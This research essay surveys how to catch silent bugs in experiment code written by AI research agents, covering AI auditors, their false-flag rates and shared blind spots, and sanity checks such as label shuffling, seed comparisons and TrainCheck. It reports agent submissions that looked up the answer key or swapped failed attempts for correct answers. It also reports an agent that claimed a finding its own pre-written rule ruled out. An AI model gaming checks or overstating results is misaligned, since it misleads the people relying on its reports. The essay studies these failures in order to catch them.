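There is less evidence on real errors in papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on 83 papers containing 91 errors, which Dong describes as serious enough for a published correction. No model found more than 21.1% of them. This result dates from May 2025, when recall on the CRED benchmark was also low, so we can't use it to judge today's models. The best precision was 6.1%, which is probably an underestimate because any real error missing from the list of 91 counted as a false flag.

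### What 936 agents found in each other's work

In the largest trial so far of agents reviewing one another, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories shared a preprint server for twelve weeks and wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarizes the results from the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists* by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and others.

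One laboratory started a journal with AI referees, which wrote 1,408 reviews for less than four cents each. The referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The agent serving as editor said that such referees cannot distinguish a disclosed weakness from a hidden one.

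When the referees stopped because the journal had run out of credit, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes had found a serious fault in each. One submission's program for verifying answers looked them up in the answer key, another's prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third's script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent saw the editor's warning, checked its own project, and found that the answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew its paper.

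Three submissions are too few to estimate a detection rate, and nobody checked for faults the editor missed. Still, reading the code quickly exposed these faults, which make a headline result false but leave little sign of it in the text.

The agents also audited studies by recomputing headline numbers from the saved output files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence of honest reporting but little evidence that the code was free of silent bugs, because if a bug has corrupted the output files, recomputing from them gives the same wrong number. In an experiment in Dong's study, an automatic check compared reports with their results files and logs. It caught all 49 cases in which these disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in all three. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one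 case, it calculated by hand that a result should be 1, where the report gave 1,000.

Such hand calculations work for small problems. When the same auditor checked 20 tables of 120 rows, each with the target values shuffled in 30% of its rows, it missed the shuffling in all 20. Shuffled targets are the same kind of fault as labels shifted by one position, and finding them requires a calculation over the whole table.

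Mismatches between a paper and its code are hard for auditors to detect. Dong cites a 2026 benchmark by Baumgärtner and Gurevych in which the best models detected 46.7% of real ones. Failed runs may be easier to spot, since the log often contains the error message, but none of these studies gave the same auditors both kinds of fault in the same projects. Agents can also misread failed runs. Maier mentions one group that plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends too many requests, and presented them as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

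### When real faults are rare

The number of false flags a reviewer has to deal with depends on how common real faults are. If a share b of scripts is faulty, and an auditor has recall r and false-flag rate f, its precision is

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

The reciprocal of this is the number of flags a person has to check per real fault. The table uses the single-step rates for Terra and the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol in the astrophysics project.

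| Scripts with a fault | Terra, one reading | Terra, eight readings | Sol, astrophysics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 7.1 | 10 | 12 |
| 1% | 33 | 50 | 60 |

If 50 of 1,000 scripts are faulty, one reading by Terra flags 31 of them and 188 of the correct scripts. At half an hour per flag, a person needs about 110 hours to check them all, or three and a half hours for each real fault. Eight readings find five or six more faults but add about 154 false flags, so each extra fault takes around 14 hours of checking. Even then, the auditor misses 14 of the 50 faulty scripts.

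The weaker agents of 2026 may well have silent bugs in a fifth of their projects, and at that rate even an auditor with a fairly high false-alarm rate is worth using. But the same auditor becomes less useful as agents make fewer mistakes, because a larger share of its flags are false alarms. A reviewer who finds that 32 of 33 flags are false will probably start skimming, and may then dismiss the one that matters. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes an AI verifier for work in economic theory, lists human review of the flags as a possible point of failure that it did not measure.

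AI auditors often have high false-flag rates. Dong cites a study by Chelate and Heuer in which AI reviewers of statistical scripts nearly always found planted flaws but also flagged 17% to 50% of correct scripts. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on published AI papers, and people had 316 flags to check in the 60 papers with at least one potentially serious flag.

The calculation somewhat understates the auditors' usefulness, because it counts every flag on "correct" code as wasted. In Dong's experiment with reports and logs, the auditor flagged 12 of the 74 supposedly clean items, and 8 of those flags were right. For example, some reports described a program's inputs as coming from a file when they were in the code itself. But a person still has to read each flag to find out whether it is useful.

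Agents can do some of that sorting by running code. In the 936-agent trial, a guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. According to Maier, 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones overturned the paper's headline conclusion. The referees' ratings were therefore a poor guide, since a person who looked only at the major criticisms would have missed almost a quarter of those that overturned the conclusion.

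### Auditors that miss the same faults

A second auditor helps only if it finds faults that the first one misses, as with human reviewers and repeated runs. If both auditors are unable to detect the same 15% of faults, together they will miss at least 15%, however good each is at finding the rest.

Models from the same family are likely to share training data and methods, so they may well share blind spots. Maier reports that agents on the same model families did share blind spots, and about two thirds of the 936 agents ran on Claude models. *Theorist Toolbox* points out that an error would go unnoticed if both the author and the verifier accepted the flawed step, or if a numerical check happened to succeed on the single seed used.

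Dong therefore requires the auditor to come from a different company than the model that wrote the code. The results on scientific code seem to support this. With the single-step text, Haiku flagged 26% of the defective functions, which it had written itself, and 18% of the correct ones in eight readings. Terra flagged 62% of the defective functions and 20% of the correct ones in a single reading. But Haiku is a small model and may be poor at auditing any code, so the gap could be due more to ability than to model family.

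Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from the same family as Haiku, raised a serious objection to only 4 of the 110 defective general-purpose functions, compared with Terra's 33. When milder objections were also counted, Sonnet flagged 59% of the defective functions and Terra 35%, but Sonnet also flagged more correct code (34% against 19%). Sonnet may have detected as many problems as Terra but rated fewer of them as serious. If so, the remedy would be to change the instruction about severity rather than switch to another company's model.

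Using models from two companies doesn't guarantee much either. Terra missed 22 of the 81 defective scientific functions in the single-step arm, and Haiku caught only 3 of those, although it caught 18 of the 59 that Terra found. The faults Terra missed were mostly hard for Haiku too, as one would expect if the task text didn't determine the correct answer.

Two auditors can also disagree, and someone must then decide between them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared two judges and found that they gave different verdicts on 438 checklist items. They did not resolve any of these disagreements.

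## Checks that expose silent bugs

A check runs the code in a case where we already know part of the right answer, whereas an AI auditor mostly reads the code and gives an opinion on it. For example, a network trained on random labels should do no better than chance on held-out data, even though nobody knows what accuracy a new method should reach.

Much of this advice is old. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* recommends two of the best-known checks, overfitting a single batch and looking at the initial loss. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) describes a library that runs checks automatically before, during and after training.

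### Six checks on five faults

The five faults in the small example experiments were unshifted labels, which teach a language model to copy its input; a doubled softmax; an augmentation option that the script never reads; an accuracy averaged over batches of unequal size; and a helper function that resets every seed to 0.

| Check | Unshifted labels | Doubled softmax | Unused augmentation option | Wrong batch average | Seeds reset to 0 |
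|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfit a single batch | No | Yes, with a strict threshold | No | No | No |
| Compare the initial loss with theory | No | No | No | No | No |
| Shuffle the labels | Yes, by shuffling the text itself | No | No | No | No |
| Recompute the metric from saved predictions | Yes, with targets from the raw text | Only if the metric is the loss | No | Yes | Only by comparing runs |
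| Compare with a reference implementation | Yes | Yes | Only if it covers the data loading | Yes | No |
| Compare seeds | No | No | Yes, if treated and control runs share a seed | No | Yes |

These entries come from working through the examples, and nobody has measured them on agents' code.

Overfitting a single batch means training on a handful of examples until the network has memorized them, which should bring the loss close to zero. With the doubled softmax and ten classes, the loss starts at 2.30 and can't fall below 1.46, so whether the test catches the bug depends on its threshold. Code with the bug can pass a test that requires only a 10% drop, to 2.07, but fails one that requires the loss to fall to 10% of its starting value, 0.23. The PyTorch library by Gwardys uses the stricter threshold, which is presumably why it warned about a real doubled softmax from Stack Overflow. A separate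 test with the looser threshold missed it.

The overfitting check can detect only bugs that keep the loss from falling, and most don't. Gwardys injected silent bugs into 191 models that had not been used to develop the library. The looser overfitting test detected 22% of the bugs, compared with 78% for the library's full set of checks. When the bug cut off the gradients halfway through the network, the overfitting test detected it in only about 1% of models, because the layers after the cut could memorize the batch on their own. The library, which also checks for weights that receive no gradient, detected 94% of these cuts. The 78% depends on the mix of bugs Gwardys injected, and most real bugs are outside the model.

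Comparing the initial loss with its theoretical value, ln C for C classes, catches none of the five faults, but it catches others. If someone reuses a network with 1,000 outputs for a ten-class problem, PyTorch raises no error, but the loss starts at about 6.91 instead of 2.30. Correctly built networks can also fail this check. EfficientNet and MNASNet, two standard image networks, start at two to six times ln C with ten classes because of their default starting weights. The ln C rule also doesn't apply to a network that has already been trained.

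Shuffling the labels breaks the link between inputs and answers, so accuracy on new data should fall to chance. If it stays higher, the network is getting the answers some other way. For the language model, the characters of the text have to be shuffled before the script builds its inputs and targets. A correct model can then learn only how common each character is, so its loss is about 2.8 at best for English letters and spaces. A model that copies its input still reaches a loss close to zero. Shuffling only the finished targets would hide the bug, because copying would no longer work.

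The shuffling check also misses test items that repeat training items. In AI Scientist-v2's arithmetic data, nearly every test expression probably also appeared in the training set. After shuffling, each copy of 3+4 would have its own random answer, so memorizing the training copies wouldn't help on the test.

Recomputing the metric from saved predictions exposes the wrong average, since 57 correct predictions out of 100 make 0.57, not 0.50. But this check only works if the saved labels are right. If the second program takes its targets from the faulty language-model script, it will reproduce the near-perfect score, so it has to take each target, the next character, from the raw text. Recomputing the metric also can't reveal that a network was never trained on cropped pictures.

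Comparing the code's output with that of a reference implementation, where one exists, covers the most faults. It is hard to decide how large a difference to tolerate, because correct programs also differ by rounding. *TTrace* sets its threshold using a mathematical bound on the rounding error. Even with a good threshold, the comparison misses any error that both programs share, which is why comparing CPU and GPU outputs could not detect most of the library bugs that Zhang and colleagues found.

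A check in Gwardys's library needs no reference but had the same difficulty with tolerances. It replaces one picture in a batch and tests whether the outputs for the other pictures change, which they shouldn't. The check exposed a real bug in GCViT, an image network in the popular timm library. GCViT's code passed information about one picture to parts of another. But the check also wrongly flagged another network, LowFormer, because of rounding. After Gwardys fixed this false alarm, the check no longer caught the mixing between pictures that had been deliberately injected into three networks.

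The seed test checks that different seeds give different runs and that the same seed gives the same run twice. GPUs can introduce small differences, so comparing the starting weights and first few batches is safer than comparing final accuracy. With the faulty helper function, those weights and batches would be identical for all five seeds. If a treated run and a control run with the same seed come out identical, the treatment had no effect, which would expose the unused augmentation option. The test only compares runs with each other, so it would miss data-loading workers that all draw the same random crops within a run.

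### Rules learned from working programs

Someone has to think of and write each of these checks. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, a tool that derives its checks from training programs that already work. It records which functions these programs call and how the model and optimiser change. It then looks for rules that always held, called training invariants, and the conditions under which they apply. One such rule is that an optimiser step changes the model's weights. When someone trains a new model, TrainCheck reports any violation.

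The motivating case for TrainCheck was BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that Hugging Face trained on 384 GPUs in 2022. The training software split most layers across GPUs, but each GPU kept its own copy of some small layers. These copies should have stayed identical, but a library bug limited the size of their gradients on only the first GPU, so they drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and nobody noticed for ten days. In a small reproduction, TrainCheck reported the drift in the third training step, one step after the faulty code first took effect.

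Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step. The two it missed were a trainer that stopped early because it had miscounted its steps and a function that left out some weights when saving a model. Monitors that looked for spikes, plateaus and anomalies in measures such as loss and accuracy detected only two of the 20, both in models that had stopped learning. Jiang and Huang (2026) say in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* that people still rely mostly on such coarse, noisy signals.

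The result is impressive, but most of the errors were unlike those in agents' experiment code. In a wider collection of 88 silent errors, Jiang and colleagues traced only 32% to the user's own code and the rest to frameworks, hardware, compilers and other components.

TrainCheck caught the data-loading workers with duplicate seeds, but it would probably miss most of the five example faults. It doesn't track ordinary Python numbers, so it can't detect a wrong average. It checks one run at a time, so it wouldn't flag five copies of the same run. It takes its rules from working programs, so it would have no rule for an option that an agent has just invented.

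False alarm rates were below 2% when the rules came from five or six programs of the same type, and below 5% when they came from only two or three. In one real case, the tool reported 100 violations, and 52 of them pointed to the bug. Most of the others were easy to dismiss, such as reports that a model never called a function it didn't need.

### Records verified before a costly run

Other systems have language models check an agent's work before it uses expensive computing time. *From Trajectories to Evidence* (Zhuang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at the Chinese technology company Kuaishou that adapt methods from papers to a recommender system. Two checkers examine each proposal, piece of code and result before it moves to the next step. Both use the same model as the agent, GLM-5.2, but neither sees the agent's reasoning.

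One checker compares the work with the evidence, such as the source paper, the existing code and the logs. The other receives the requirements of the next step and, without seeing the work, lists what it must contain. The harness then looks for anything missing. The agent fixes the problems and resubmits, up to a fixed number of attempts.

| Measure | Without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
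| Proposals that pass | 73.3% | 100% |
| Completeness of the code | 92% | 97% |
| Observability (whether the run records what the next step needs) | 67% | 100% |
| Alignment of the code with the proposal | 50% | 52% |

Alignment, the measure that matters most for silent bugs, hardly changed. The number of passing proposals rose from 11 of 15 to all 15, but this shows only that the agent could satisfy the checkers within three more tries. Zhuang and colleagues note that checkers using the same model may share the agent's blind spots, which could explain why alignment didn't improve. They didn't try a checker from another model family.

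After a run, the system keeps a conclusion only if the code implemented the proposed change, the run finished, the comparison followed the protocol, and the paper's central mechanism was still there. It saved 9 of 14 candidate conclusions as permanent records and withheld the other 5.

One record concerns a sparse gate, a component that stayed almost inactive through three repair attempts on four datasets. The record includes an instruction for later agents to find out why the gate is inactive before tuning it further. Measuring the gate's activity was in effect a manipulation check, without which an agent looking only at the scores might have concluded that sparse gates don't help.

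A reproduction can match the published ranking of models and still contain a bug that affects all of them. In a test on public data, the agents reproduced five published recommender models, and Zhuang and colleagues stress that the ranking of the five matched the original. But every score was 0.034 to 0.051 lower than the published one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That drop is much larger than the 0.0017 gap between the two best models in the original. It could come from different data preparation or from a bug in code that all five models shared, and the matching ranking is consistent with either.

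### A reviewer that reruns the study

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), the research agent ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, and a reviewer running on another company's model, Claude Opus 5.5, repeated the calculations before the paper was final. The agent had to provide a single command that regenerated every reported number, table and figure. The reviewer ran this command on a copy of the project, checked that the plans were older than the results, and wrote a review. The agent then had two hours to respond.

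The reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in all five drafts, and its main objections were about interpretation rather than faulty code. The most serious concerned a study of whether embeddings of satellite data help match wetlands with similar water levels over the year. The agent had planned a version of the shuffling check, in which it reassigned the embeddings at random, as well as runs with other seeds. These controls produced changes as large as the real embeddings did. The agent still presented the improvement as a finding in the draft's abstract, ignoring a rule it had written before it saw the results. After the review, the paper said that "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established".

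Fujimura acknowledges that rerunning the agent's own code differs from writing an independent implementation. A rerun would not reveal any of the five example faults. The script with the wrong average, for example, would print 0.50 again. To find such faults, the reviewer would have to reimplement at least the evaluation from the plan.

The absence of reported code faults in the reviews is therefore weak evidence that the code was right. The study also had only five runs and none without the reviewer for comparison, so it can't show how much the review improved the papers.

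### Who should write the checks

An agent that misreads a task will often write checks that its wrong code passes. This risk is small for overfitting a batch or comparing results across seeds, because these checks barely depend on the experiment's topic. A harness could run them on every project without involving the agent.

Recomputing a metric is riskier, because it requires knowing what the metric should be. For example, a script for shape-weighted accuracy might count all the shapes in a row instead of the distinct ones. If the same agent writes the program that recomputes the metric, it may well repeat the mistake. A person could instead work out one small case by hand. Suppose one row contains two triangles, a circle and a square, another contains four triangles, and the model gets only the first row right. The correct weights are 3 and 1, so the score should be 3/4. The faulty script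 gives both rows a weight of 4 and returns 1/2. Writing such a case takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of the code.

Even general checks sometimes need a person to state what the code should do. Gwardys's library can detect when training changes a layer that was supposed to stay fixed, but only if the user has declared which layers should stay fixed.

Someone other than the coding agent should probably write the test cases from the plan, before the code exists. Nobody has tested this on research agents. A trial could give such test cases to half the agents, then count the planted and natural bugs left in each group's finished work.

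An outside critic doesn't always remove the problem. In another of Fujimura's projects, on crop diversity in Switzerland, the agent planned to calibrate and validate its method with the same map, which would have hidden the map's errors. After a critique by GPT-6 Astra, it switched to farmers' declarations. The reviewer later objected that the declarations served both as the truth and as the labels for auditing it.

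### What the checks cost

Most of the checks take little time compared with the experiments they test. Gwardys's full set took a median of one second per model, and six seconds for a language model with 91 million parameters. Recomputing a metric takes seconds, and the seed test needs only a few training steps. Shuffling the labels requires a full training run, which adds 10% to the computing time of an experiment with two conditions and five seeds. With a reference implementation, most of the effort goes into finding or writing one.

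TrainCheck usually slowed training by less than 2% when it checked 100 rules. Two toy programs took 1.4 and 1.6 times as long, and many agents' experiments are closer in size to these. Deriving the rules took up to 38 hours, but this is done only once for each set of example programs. Fujimura's reviewer needed 20 to 73 minutes per paper, or about 7% of the time the agents had spent on the drafts.

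False alarms also take time. Gwardys's library reported a failure for 6% of the 191 unmodified models and at least a warning for 23%. Many of these reports were true but harmless, such as weights that the chosen task never uses. Gwardys suggests paying most attention to warnings that appear after a change to the code. That would suit research agents, which change their code often and could compare the reports automatically. But nobody has tested whether agents would respond to a new warning by fixing the bug or by explaining it away.
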